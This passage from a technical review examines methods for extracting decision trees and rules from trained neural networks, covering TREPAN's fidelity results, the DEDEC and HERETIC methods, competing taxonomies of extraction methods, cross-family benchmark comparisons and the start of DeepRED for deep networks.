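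An elevator-control network provides more direct evidence. Crites and Barto had trained it to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. At each decision, it estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it. TREPAN learned from 16,623 decisions that the network made when all passengers were travelling down. The resulting tree had four tests and agreed with the network 89.4% of the time on new downward traffic. Agreement was 90.8% when some passengers travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic.

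Craven then plotted the network's estimates of the value of stopping and of continuing for a sample of decisions. Nearly all the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred where the two estimates were almost equal. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for these cases.

This makes a 10% disagreement much less worrying for someone who wants to know the controller's general strategy. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the tree ran the elevators, because all the test situations came from runs controlled by the network. A different choice changes where the elevators go next, so the tree might reach situations that the network never did. Close decisions can also be important, as in medical diagnosis, where they are often the ones the network is most likely to get wrong.

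### Which parts of TREPAN mattered?

Craven tested what each part of the algorithm contributed by removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring fidelity on the six problems as the trees grew.

| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Only one condition per test | Lower on most problems for the same number of tests |
| One model of the data for the whole tree | Almost none |
| Cases drawn uniformly, without a model of the data | Clearly lower on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults |
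| No generated cases | Lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters; little change on protein coding and voting; higher on telephone faults |
| Tree grown one whole level at a time | Almost none |

M-of-N tests made the biggest difference on promoters, where a tree with one such test matched the network better than much larger trees with single-condition tests. The comparison somewhat favors M-of-N tests, because it counts a test with ten conditions as one test.

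Two of the more elaborate parts of TREPAN, best-first growth and local models of the data, made no measurable difference to fidelity.

The telephone result shows that dependencies between features can still matter. Without generated cases, fidelity rose from 89.3% to more than 95%. Many features of a telephone line depend on one another, but TREPAN's models mostly didn't capture these dependencies, so many of the cases it generated were combinations that don't occur. Craven proposed generating more realistic cases with a Bayesian network, which represents dependencies between features explicitly. Generated cases therefore help only if they are realistic enough, which a user can check by building a second tree without them and comparing the two trees on held-out data.

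### Later versions

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes a version of TREPAN by Dancey and colleagues that generates cases in the same way but builds an ordinary CART tree, whose tests each use a single feature. Dancey developed this approach as ExTree in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008). Across standard data sets, ExTree's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data and had high fidelity to the networks. On an artificial problem based on a sine curve, fidelity rose as ExTree generated more cases. Each single-feature test is easier to read, but Craven's results suggest that a tree often needs more of them to match the network equally well.

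Craven had conceded that TREPAN can't describe a network's numerical predictions without first turning them into classes. Other versions addressed this limit. Dancey extracted model trees, which have a formula at each leaf instead of a class, and Karim and Zhou's *X-TREPAN* (2015) extended TREPAN to regression problems. Dancey still listed generating realistic cases as future work, along with better measures of comprehensibility.

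### Unusual cases and guarantees

Craven measured fidelity on held-out examples because they reflect how often each kind of case occurs, but a high score can hide failures on rare cases. If one kind of patient makes up 1% of the data, a tree could disagree with the network about every such patient and lose only one percentage point of fidelity.

One remedy is to measure fidelity on more than one set of inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how attackers can copy a model by querying it, measures agreement on a normal test set and on 3,000 cases drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. Another remedy is to report fidelity separately for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does, so that readers can see which branches to trust.

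A stricter goal is a tree that matches the model's answer on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Vidal and Schiffer achieved this in 2020 for ensembles of decision trees, with an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent tree. The problem is NP-hard, and their method depends on how an ensemble divides up the inputs.

TREPAN does not guarantee that its tree will reach a given fidelity. Craven showed that the time needed to expand a node grows only polynomially with the number of cases and features, but could not show how much computation it takes to reach a given fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap with a related algorithm, TREPAC, which chooses the number of training cases so that, with high probability, the tree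 reaches a stated fidelity on cases from the same distribution.

In the simplest case, the tree makes no errors on its training cases. Suppose the aim is 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. A tree with a true fidelity below 80% has less than a 0.8ᵐ chance of agreeing with the model on all m random cases. But the algorithm chooses among many possible trees, and one might fit by chance. Ozaki and colleagues counted 3²², or about 31 billion, trees with three tests over their 22 features. Multiplying 0.8ᵐ by that number gives less than 0.1 once m reaches 119. Their own formula, which also covers trees that make some errors, gives 124.

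They tested TREPAC on four language models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. The models had to choose "he" or "she" in sentences that gave a person's birth period, location and occupation. The trees showed that the models associated occupations with gender, most often nurses with women. Only 360 sentences were possible, however, and some settings required larger samples. Running each model once on every sentence would have given the trees' exact fidelity.

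Ozaki and colleagues noted that their guarantee would be hard to extend to TREPAN, because TREPAN draws new cases separately for each branch and so changes the distribution. A simpler check is to test the finished tree on fresh random cases. If it agrees with the network on 11 in a row, that is enough for 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. So few cases are enough because the check has to cover only one tree, rather than billions of possible trees. It works however the tree was built, but the fresh cases must come from the distribution that the user cares about.

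### The same answers for different reasons

Even a tree that passes such a check may use different features from the network. One of the heart-disease trees in Craven's thesis starts with a test that classifies a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. One condition is high fasting blood sugar, which most doctors would consider a warning sign. The network may have learned this association from its 303 patients, or TREPAN may have added the condition because it slightly improved the test. We can't tell which from the tree's fidelity. Someone could find out by changing only the blood sugar of patients who meet exactly four conditions and running the network again.

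*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) provides a clearer example, though its purpose was different. It describes Trepan Reloaded, a version of TREPAN that uses an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, to give priority to features that correspond to more general concepts. Features missing from the ontology are ignored. On a network that decided loan applications, Trepan Reloaded's trees had an average fidelity of 92.6%, almost the same as the 92.8% for standard TREPAN.

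Yet the two methods produced quite different small trees. The standard tree used credit history and education. The ontology contained neither, so Trepan Reloaded left them out and split on gender first. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach different conclusions depending on which tree they saw, and the fidelity figures would give little reason to prefer either.

### Can people use the trees?

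Like other researchers, Craven used counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility, but a count of tests can be misleading. A protein-coding tree in the thesis has only two tests, but the first requires 11 of 13 conditions and the second requires 14 of 28. It would take about 40 million conjunctive rules to express the second test alone.

The conditions are also awkward to interpret. Three conditions in the first test are the absence of the stop codons TAG, TAA and TGA, which mark the end of a protein. Because the test allows any two conditions to fail, the tree can still classify a sequence as coding when it contains one of these codons. A biologist would have to work through the whole list to notice this.

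*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reported a user study in which participants answered questions using decision trees extracted from a model and using lists or sets of rules. According to Confalonieri and colleagues, participants did at least as well with the trees, even though the trees were much larger than the rule lists. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well people can use explanations in different formats.

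Confalonieri and colleagues asked 63 volunteers to use trees from standard TREPAN and from Trepan Reloaded. The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances, and 28 of them had doctorates.

| Task | Standard TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% correct, 43 seconds | 94% correct, 24 seconds |
| Judge a statement about which features matter | 78% correct, 28 seconds | 90% correct, 21 seconds |
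| Find an action that would change the outcome | 49% correct, 117 seconds | 67% correct, 58 seconds |

People were slower and less accurate with more complex trees. But they still did better with trees built with an ontology after the researchers allowed for complexity, which suggests that familiar terms help too. The third task is closest to what a rejected loan applicant would want to know, and even this well-educated group got it wrong about half the time with standard TREPAN.

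All these questions were about the tree, so a volunteer who answered every one correctly could still be wrong about the network in the 7% to 12% of cases where the tree and the network disagreed.

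## What do eclectic methods combine, and are the three classes distinct?

TREPAN learns about a network only from its outputs. Eclectic methods also learn from the outputs, but they use information from inside the network to guide the learning. The standard example is DEDEC ("decision detection by rule extraction from neural networks"), which Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich described in a 1994 technical report and at a 1996 workshop in Brighton.

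### DEDEC

Duch's *Understanding the data* describes DEDEC as seeking the least information by which the network distinguishes a case from others. For example, the five-input unit from earlier has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. In the case where only x1 and x2 are true, knowing that x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false is enough to establish that the unit is on.

Duch gives three steps:

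1. Rank the inputs by importance, using the network's weights.
2. Find clusters of cases that are similar on the most important inputs, using a nearest-neighbour method.
3. Learn rules from these cases with a symbolic learning program, using only the important inputs.

Corbett-Clark describes the second step differently, saying that DEDEC clusters the inputs instead of the cases. In both accounts, the weights reduce the number of possible rules the learner has to consider. Corbett-Clark thought the algorithm was otherwise similar to Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method.

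Each true-or-false input that DEDEC drops halves the number of combinations, but the ranking has to keep every input that matters. On the five-input unit, dropping x4 loses nothing because its weight is zero. Dropping x5 as well would force a learner to give the same answer to cases that need different ones. For example, when x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false, the unit is on if x5 is false and off if x5 is true. Any rules about x1, x2 and x3 alone would be wrong for at least 4 of the 32 possible combinations.

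Ranking inputs is harder in a network with hidden units, because each input affects the output along several paths. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe one early score, the causal index of Baba, Enbutu and Yoda (1990), which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. The index works badly on the symmetry detector from the start of the report. One of the detector's hidden units responds when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and the other when it is negative, so their incoming weights have opposite signs. Both units suppress the output about equally, so the products cancel and all six inputs score about zero, although the answer depends on every input. GLARE, a 1999 method that ranks inputs by the size of the weights, should avoid this problem.

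Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich tested DEDEC on the MONKS problems and a mushroom classification task, using three kinds of network. Corbett-Clark reports that the extracted rules were very simple and accurate in every case, but that both data sets were artificial and came from rules. The tests show that DEDEC could recover a short description when one existed, but not how well it would work with a misleading ranking or on a network whose behaviour has no short description.

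This kind of method doesn't need the network's weights. In 1993, Goh ranked inputs by changing them and measuring the effect on the output, without using the network's internals. DEDEC could use Goh's ranking in its first step and keep the other two steps the same, but it would then be a pedagogical method.

### HERETIC

Ridwan Al Iqbal's HERETIC, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* introduced in 2011, combines the approaches in another way. It learns from examples, as pedagogical methods do, but it learns about one unit at a time:

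1. Train the network with a very steep logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−mx)), with m at about 100 or more. A net input of only 0.05 then gives an activation of 0.99, so nearly every unit is close to fully on or fully off.
2. Run the training examples through the network and record the inputs and output of every hidden and output unit.
3. For each unit, use C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts whether the unit is on from the states of the units in the layer below.
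4. Turn the trees into rules, and replace each hidden unit in the output rules with its own rules until only the inputs remain.
5. Shorten the result with Espresso, a program that simplifies logical formulas.

Iqbal argued that learning one tree for a whole network is hard and offers little advantage over learning a tree from the original data. A single unit should be easier to describe, and often is, but the earlier unit with 50 equal weights would need a tree with at least 126 trillion leaves for an exact description. The argument also leaves out TREPAN's main advantage, which is that the network can label as many new cases as the learner needs, whereas HERETIC uses only the training examples.

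Iqbal calculated that the running time is proportional to the number of examples, the number of units and the square of the widest layer's size. This is far faster than an exponential search, but the calculation leaves out the growth in the number of rules during substitution. If an output rule requires five hidden units to be on, and each has four rules, substitution can produce up to 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to simplify.

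The paper reports results on seven data sets, averaged over 20 runs. The fourth column below gives the highest fidelity possible given the gap between the two accuracies.

| Problem | Network accuracy | HERETIC accuracy | Highest possible fidelity | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.83% | 94.75% | 99.92% | 99.43% |
| Breast cancer | 95.57% | 95.87% | 99.70% | 98.35% |
| Heart disease | 87.83% | 85.33% | 97.50% | 99.10% |
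| Voting | 96.35% | 96.54% | 99.81% | 99.34% |
| MONKS 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MONKS 2 | 98.84% | 97.45% | 98.61% | 98.74% |
| MONKS 3 | 100% | 99.43% | 99.43% | 99.19% |

The reported fidelity is too high on heart disease and slightly too high on MONKS 2. On MONKS 3, the network made no mistakes, so the rules' fidelity should equal their accuracy, but it doesn't. Iqbal may have measured fidelity and accuracy on different cases, perhaps using the training examples for fidelity, or some figures may be wrong. The paper's comparison with TREPAN has the same problem. On promoters, TREPAN's accuracy was 9.41 percentage points below the network's, so its fidelity can be at most 90.59%, but the paper reports 94.22%.

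HERETIC's accuracy was close to the network's on every problem, so the rules probably matched the networks well. Iqbal also wrote that the simplification step keeps the rules compact, but gave no counts of rules or antecedents, so readers can't tell whether the rules were short enough to understand.

### Three meanings of "eclectic"

HERETIC fits a decision tree to each hidden and output unit, using the units' activations on the training examples rather than the weights. It then combines the rules from these trees, which matches Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's definition of a decompositional method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use that label for CRED, a 2001 method by Sato and Tsukimoto that also fits a decision tree to each unit.

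Iqbal called HERETIC eclectic because it learns rules from examples instead of analysing weights. The 1995 survey had used the word for methods that use knowledge of the architecture or weights to help a symbolic learner. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use a third definition, under which an eclectic method examines the units but extracts rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. DEDEC fits the second and third definitions. HERETIC fits the first and arguably the second, but not the third, because its rules initially describe single units.

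These definitions account for many of the disagreements over individual methods. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, also sorted several of them:

| Method | Corbett-Clark | Zhou | El Mekkaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDEC | Pedagogical | Eclectic | Eclectic |
| Validity interval analysis | Functional | Pedagogical | Eclectic |
| Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method | Pedagogical | Eclectic | Pedagogical and eclectic |

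Validity interval analysis is eclectic under El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition, because it uses every weight in the network but its rules go from inputs to outputs. It fits the survey's definition much less well, because its core is a test of proposed rules rather than a symbolic learner. Zhou and Iqbal both called it pedagogical, and Duch called it global, a label that emphasises what the rules describe.

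Corbett-Clark allowed pedagogical methods to use a network's weights, as long as the structure of the rules didn't copy the structure of the network. DEDEC is pedagogical by that standard, but not by the definition El Mekkaoui and colleagues give, which excludes any method that uses the network's internals.

The 1994 method is harder to classify. It must check whether a proposed rule holds for every case the rule covers, and Corbett-Clark notes that it can do this with either validity interval analysis or a version of the M-of-N algorithm, both of which use the network's weights. However, the part that proposes and generalises rules needs only the results of these checks. The method therefore counts as eclectic if one includes the component that checks the rules, and pedagogical otherwise.

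Towell and Shavlik considered Saito and Nakano's method fundamentally similar to Subset because both search through combinations of conditions. Craven called it global, and Iqbal, as well as El Mekkaoui and colleagues, call it pedagogical, because it tests each combination on the whole network. These views are compatible because the first is about how the method searches and the second is about what it examines, but only what it examines affects its class in the 1995 taxonomy.

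Bologna's IMLP, from 1996, connects each hidden unit to a single input and makes the unit either fully on or fully off, so each unit is a test such as "age is above 40". C4.5 then learns rules from the hidden units' outputs, and these are also rules about the inputs. Corbett-Clark called IMLP decompositional, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it eclectic, and both labels are reasonable. On three data sets, IMLP needed between 5 and 30 rules to match the accuracy of an ordinary network and of C4.5.

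### Other ways to sort the methods

Craven's scheme has only two main classes: local methods, which extract rules for single units, and global methods, which extract rules for the whole network. A method that uses the weights can still be global, so Craven could easily classify validity interval analysis. El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate Craven's local class with the decompositional and eclectic classes combined, but this doesn't fit DEDEC, whose rules concern inputs and outputs.

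"Local" and "global" have since acquired another meaning, which makes older papers easy to misread. Researchers now usually call an explanation local if it covers one case and global if it covers the model's behaviour on all cases. KT is local in Craven's sense but global in the modern sense. El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 distinct methods in the papers they reviewed, of which 78 were global and three were local by the modern definition.

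*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the original taxonomy to other types of network, including recurrent ones, and to other forms of explanation. According to Zhou, it added a fourth class, compositional methods, mainly for algorithms that extract finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Such an algorithm typically runs sequences of symbols through the network and groups similar patterns of hidden-unit activation. Each group becomes a state, and the algorithm records which symbol leads from one state to another.

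These methods examine the hidden units, but they aren't strictly decompositional because they don't extract a separate rule for each unit and then combine them. They aren't eclectic either, because they have no pedagogical component. The new class has an advantage for distributed representations, because when a pattern over many units carries a feature, a description of the whole pattern may make sense even if descriptions of the separate units don't. El Mekkaoui and colleagues make a similar point about feedforward networks, where the right intermediate terms may be patterns over groups of hidden units.

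The 1998 revision also called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had been a "disparate collection of empirical results". Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave recurrent networks their own taxonomy.

Corbett-Clark used six classes: decompositional, pedagogical, functional, rule refinement, sensitivity analysis and fuzzy. Functional methods, such as validity interval analysis, calculate the network's range of outputs for a range of inputs. They can therefore prove a rule about infinitely many inputs, which methods that run the network on one case at a time cannot do. The other classes are defined less consistently, since "fuzzy" describes the form of the rules and "rule refinement" describes a purpose. Corbett-Clark put the M-of-N algorithm under rule refinement, though it also works unit by unit, and acknowledged that the classes overlap.

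El Mekkaoui and colleagues kept the three original classes but added a separate classification by technique:

| Technique | How it produces rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explore and test | Searches possible rules and tests them | KT, Subset, Saito and Nakano's method, validity interval analysis |
| Induced models | Learns a tree or another readable model | TREPAN, CRED |
| Attribution | Finds the inputs that matter most | DEDEC, GLARE |
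| Optimisation | Finds inputs that maximise the output for a class | Methods using ant colony search |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these | IMLP |

This puts Saito and Nakano's method in the same group as Subset, as Towell and Shavlik had done, without implying that both use the network's internals to the same extent. But DEDEC again fits poorly. Attribution describes its first step, but its last step is symbolic learning, so "hybrid" would describe the whole method better. The review also classifies Chattopadhyay and colleagues' causal attributions inconsistently. They are pedagogical in the text, because they don't use the network's internals, but eclectic in a table.

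### Explaining a network or using one

Zhou proposed distinguishing rule extraction by its purpose. Rule extraction "for" neural networks is meant to explain how a trained network works, while extraction "using" neural networks is meant to produce accurate, readable rules about the data, with the network as a tool.

The two aims conflict whenever the network is wrong, as they did for the M-of-N rules that left out their networks' mistakes.

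Zhou and colleagues had met this problem with their own algorithm for ensembles, which gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. Zhou concluded that researchers should stop using fidelity to judge rules about the data, or accuracy to judge explanations of a network. Consistency and comprehensibility matter for both purposes.

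This is a useful correction, because the 1995 list of four quality measures doesn't indicate which ones matter for which purpose. But dropping fidelity completely goes too far. Someone who wants rules about the data may have few correct answers, while a good network can label any number of extra cases. Fidelity is the only measure available on those cases, and if the network is usually right, improving fidelity will usually improve accuracy too. In most of TREPAN's tests, for example, the trees were less accurate than the networks, so higher fidelity could have made them more accurate.

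The same algorithm can serve either of the purposes Zhou distinguishes, so the distinction doesn't replace the three classes. For example, someone might use TREPAN to audit a bank's network, or to get a readable tree and then discard the network.

### One scale or two?

Translucency combines two things that can vary separately: what a method inspects, and what its rules are about when it first extracts them. Separating the two gives this table:

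| What the method inspects | Rules about single units | Rules from inputs to outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network's answers | None | TREPAN, Saito and Nakano's method |
| Activations of hidden units | HERETIC, CRED | IMLP |
| Weights | KT, Subset, M-of-N algorithm | DEDEC, validity interval analysis |

A single scale from "black box" to "fully open" works for TREPAN and KT, because each is at the same end in both what it inspects and what its rules describe. DEDEC and validity interval analysis are harder to place, because they inspect the weights but write rules about inputs and outputs. Both can be labelled eclectic, but the word suggests a mixture of two other methods, which validity interval analysis is not.

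Two scales are therefore better, and also more useful for choosing a method. The first shows how much access to the network a method needs. An outside auditor who can only submit cases and see the answers can use TREPAN but not KT or DEDEC. The second shows where errors may arise, since KT has to treat hidden units as on or off to chain its rules, but validity interval analysis doesn't.

The scales aren't completely independent. The top left of the table is empty because a method can't write rules about hidden units without any information about them. A method's position on the second scale can also differ between its intermediate and final rules. KT, NeuroRule and HERETIC all replace the terms for hidden units, so their final rules mention only inputs. Classifying these methods requires knowing how they produced those rules. Compositional methods would need another column, for rules about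 patterns over many hidden units.

Neither scale distinguishes methods that prove their rules from methods that infer them from examples. DEDEC and validity interval analysis fall in the same cell, but only validity interval analysis proves its rules.

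## Which family did better on the same tasks?

Few researchers have run methods from different families on the same problems, and neither family did better every time. TREPAN matched ordinary networks slightly better than the M-of-N algorithm did. NeuroRule, a decompositional method, did especially well on credit data, where it could prune the network first. Craven's thesis has the most informative test, because it applied both methods to exactly the same networks.

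### The M-of-N algorithm against TREPAN

Craven ran both methods on the networks trained with soft weight-sharing for promoters and NETtalk. Each network had at most one hidden layer of 20 units. To compare sizes, Craven turned each TREPAN tree into rules, one per leaf.

| | NETtalk, M-of-N | NETtalk, TREPAN | Promoters, M-of-N | Promoters, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
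| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Number of rules | 17.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Antecedents in the rules | 661.9 | 337.0 | 119.6 | 217.7 |
| Conditions, counting each tree test once | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. Craven reported a significant difference in fidelity for promoters, where TREPAN led by 2.4 percentage points, or about 11 of the 468 sequences.

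On the promoter task, which method gives the smaller description depends on how tests are counted. The M-of-N rules have just over half as many antecedents as TREPAN's, but converting TREPAN's tree into rules repeats the root test in every rule. If each test is counted once, the two methods tie, though only the M-of-N rules can include terms for hidden units. On NETtalk, TREPAN's description was much shorter by either count, perhaps because the M-of-N algorithm writes rules for every unit.

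TREPAN also seems to have copied more of the promoter networks' mistakes. The networks were wrong on 7.9% of cases. The accuracies and fidelities in the table imply that TREPAN's trees repeated about two-thirds of those errors, while the M-of-N rules repeated about half. This is consistent with the M-of-N algorithm's use of the correct answers, but the difference is only about five sequences.

If anything, the conditions favoured the M-of-N algorithm, because Craven had added soft weight-sharing to help it. But the test didn't include networks built from an expert's rules, which Towell and Shavlik had designed the algorithm for.

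### Credit scoring

*Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* tests four methods on three real credit data sets. The methods are NeuroRule; TREPAN; NeuroLinear, a relative of NeuroRule that produces oblique rules; and Nefclass, which learns fuzzy rules. The researchers used each data set twice, once with its original numerical values and once with those values divided into ranges.

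NeuroRule, NeuroLinear and TREPAN all produced very concise rules or trees that predicted well compared with C4.5's. The researchers singled out NeuroRule because its rules were easy to understand on all three data sets when the values were divided into ranges. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) extended this work.

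This is the best evidence that a decompositional method can do well on a pruned network, though it concerns readability more than accuracy, since TREPAN also predicted well. Dividing the values into ranges suits NeuroRule, which works with true-or-false inputs. Setiono also helped invent NeuroRule, so an independent test of whether loan officers find its rules easier to use would be more convincing.

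### The Queensland group's methods

Golea, Andrews, Diederich, Tickle and others at Queensland wrote the technical report *An evaluation and comparison of techniques for extracting and refining rules* (1996). The group's own methods also allow a rough comparison, because researchers have applied one from each class to the same mushroom data. The task is to classify 8,124 cases as edible or poisonous.

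RULEX, which is decompositional, needed one rule with three conditions to reach 98.5% accuracy. DEDEC, the eclectic method, reached 99.8% with 26 rules. RULENEG, which is pedagogical, produced 300 rules with more than 8,000 conditions and was only 91.0% accurate. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 learning method was more accurate than RULENEG, at 98.0%, but still needed 155 rules.

These figures come from separate experiments on different networks, including RULEX's own special kind, so they are weaker evidence against the pedagogical family than they appear. The task is also unusually easy to summarise. A single rule, that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells of anything other than almond or anise, is right 98.5% of the time, and C4.5 reached 99.8% with three rules and no network. The results do show that some pedagogical methods can badly miss a short description even when one exists.

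### Benchmarks within the pedagogical family

Later studies used far more data sets but compared pedagogical methods only with each other or with ordinary rule learners. Even those comparisons were uncommon. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) reviewed 21 earlier methods and found that only three had been explicitly compared with another pedagogical method by their own developers, in each case TREPAN. Fourteen of the 21 had been tried on six data sets or fewer.

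*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, 2015), one of the larger studies, introduced a method called ALPA. ALPA creates artificial cases near training examples that the model classifies with low confidence, then uses the model to label them, so the new cases are concentrated around the boundary between classes. On 25 data sets, with neural networks and two other kinds of model, ALPA's rules were significantly more accurate and more faithful to the model than those from ordinary rule learners.

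Arzamasov and colleagues questioned how much such results depend on the size of the rules. ALPA's rule sets were about as large as the ordinary ones, but neither had a size limit. In experiments on 30 data sets, Arzamasov and colleagues trained a complex model on 100 or 400 examples, generated thousands of new ones, and fitted a tree or rule set to the real and generated examples together. This let them change how the examples were generated while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

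Almost every generator improved large trees. But with 400 examples, six generators tended to make trees less accurate than ordinary ones when the researchers limited each tree to eight leaves or tuned its size. These six included uniform random drawing and the generators most like ALPA's and TREPAN's. Four others consistently improved the trees. These four keep each new case close to real ones on all features together, whereas the generator modelled on TREPAN's treats each feature separately. With one of the four, kernel density estimation on all features together, the tuned trees beat ordinary ones in 479 of 750 runs, lost in 207 and tied in 64.

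This fits Craven's finding that unrealistic generated cases lowered TREPAN's fidelity on telephone faults. But the experiment doesn't test TREPAN directly, because the complex models were random forests and boosted trees, the features were all numerical, and it left out M-of-N tests and the local models that TREPAN builds further down a tree. Arzamasov and colleagues left a comparison with decompositional methods for later work.

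Using more measures doesn't always show which method is better either. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* tested five extractors that all treat the model as a black box. The researchers scored the rules on eight measures and found too little evidence to call any extractor better than the others.

### Why the results are hard to combine

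Averaging fidelity figures from many papers for each family could mislead, partly because fidelity depends heavily on the network. Craven ran TREPAN twice on the same promoter data with the same settings, and its fidelity was 89.1% for networks with ordinary training and 91.7% for those with soft weight-sharing. This 2.6-point difference is larger than TREPAN's lead over the M-of-N algorithm, so comparing TREPAN's score on one set of networks with a rival's score on the other could easily give the wrong winner.

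Methods that prune or retrain a network are also hard to compare with others, because their reported fidelity may be to the altered network. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a pruned network agrees with the original on 92% of cases, and the extracted rules agree with the pruned network on 97%. The rules could then agree with the original on anywhere from 89% to 95% of cases. If TREPAN's tree agrees with the original on 93%, these figures don't show whether the tree or the rules are more faithful to the original.

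Tests on data sets with the same name can also differ. On promoters, the M-of-N rules had 99% fidelity in Towell and Shavlik's test and 89.3% in Craven's. But Towell and Shavlik used 106 sequences instead of Craven's 468, measured fidelity on training examples instead of held-out ones, and built their networks from an expert's rules. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

Even a test on held-out examples favours some methods over others. Robert Andrews, Alan Tickle and Joachim Diederich discuss the reason in a chapter of *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, edited by Dybowski and Gant (2001). If real cases occupy only part of the input space, a network can be accurate there and still compute something complicated elsewhere. Rules that describe the network everywhere may then be long, but the extra length doesn't improve their score on a test set of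 realistic cases. TREPAN concentrates on realistic cases, so this kind of test suits it. A test on uniformly drawn inputs might favour a method that works from the weights.

The same chapter defines consistency as whether repeated runs on one trained network produce the same rule set. The definition described earlier instead compares the answers of rules from different training sessions. KT is always consistent in the chapter's sense because its search has no random step. TREPAN draws random cases, so it may not be, even if its trees nearly always give the same answers.

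Rule size has similar problems. The 1994 learning method's mushroom rules averaged about 43 conditions each, although the data have only 22 attributes, because a rule can mention several values of one attribute separately, as in "not fishy and not foul and not musty". If another program writes "smell is almond, anise or none", that could be counted as one condition or three.

Most methods can trade accuracy for simplicity. *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (Duch, Setiono and Żurada, 2004) treats this choice as part of extraction. TREPAN's promoter trees ranged from about 24 conditions to more than 100, so a method that produced 60 could look better or worse than TREPAN depending on which tree was used. A fairer comparison would plot fidelity against size for both methods over a range of settings.

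### Does a small, pruned network favour decompositional methods?

Andrews, Tickle and Diederich argued in Dybowski and Gant's book that most decompositional methods are practical only if the network has close to the minimum number of hidden units. Many also need each unit to represent one distinct concept. But the chapter cites a 1996 result by Bartlett that bounds a network's error on new cases using the size of its weights instead of the number of its units. A network can therefore predict well with many more hidden units than it needs, even if none of them represents a distinct concept.

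The experiments agree with this expectation but are a weak test of it. NeuroRule stood out on credit data after pruning, and TREPAN had the advantage on Craven's unpruned networks, but the studies also differed in their data and in the decompositional method they used. TREPAN did well in both, so it seems to do reasonably well with or without a small network, while decompositional methods seem to need one.

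There is no comparison of decompositional and pedagogical methods on large networks to report. The networks in Craven's comparison had at most 20 hidden units. TREPAN also handled the much larger telephone-fault ensemble, but Craven didn't run a decompositional method on it. The case for pedagogical methods on large networks therefore rests on how they work.

Pedagogical methods don't always do well, however. The 2001 chapter reports that validity interval analysis did not produce a complete set of rules for a network that learned to read aloud, and that Saito and Nakano's method produced an exceedingly large number of rules on a fairly simple medical problem. RULENEG also produced very many rules on the mushroom data. All these methods produced conjunctive rules, whereas the two methods in Craven's comparison could both use M-of-N conditions and had similar results. The form of the rules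 may matter as much as a method's family.

Neither family has a clear theoretical advantage. The same chapter describes Golea's proofs that finding the shortest list of conjunctive rules for a whole network and finding the best single M-of-N rule for one unit are both NP-hard.

A better experiment would use the same rule language and learning program for both approaches. Craven pointed out that TREPAN can describe either a single hidden unit or a whole network. One could therefore fit trees to the separate units of a network and chain them together, then fit a single tree to the same network as a whole. Repeating this with 5, 50 and 500 hidden units, before and after pruning, would show whether which approach works better depends on network size.

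## Does either approach work on deep networks?

Both approaches can now produce rules for networks with several hidden layers. How easy the rules are to understand depends mostly on how many there are and whether each input is meaningful by itself.

### DeepRED

When Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, presented their method, they knew of no algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on extracting rules from a deep network. They extended CRED, the 2001 method that fits a decision tree to each unit. DeepRED handles one class at a time and works backwards from the output:

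1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. Use C4.5 to learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Its tests are conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5".
3. For each different condition in that tree, learn another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat step 3 until the conditions concern only inputs.
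5. Substitute the rules into one another, starting from the output, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

The trees choose their own cut-offs, so DeepRED doesn't need units to be almost fully on or off, as KT did.

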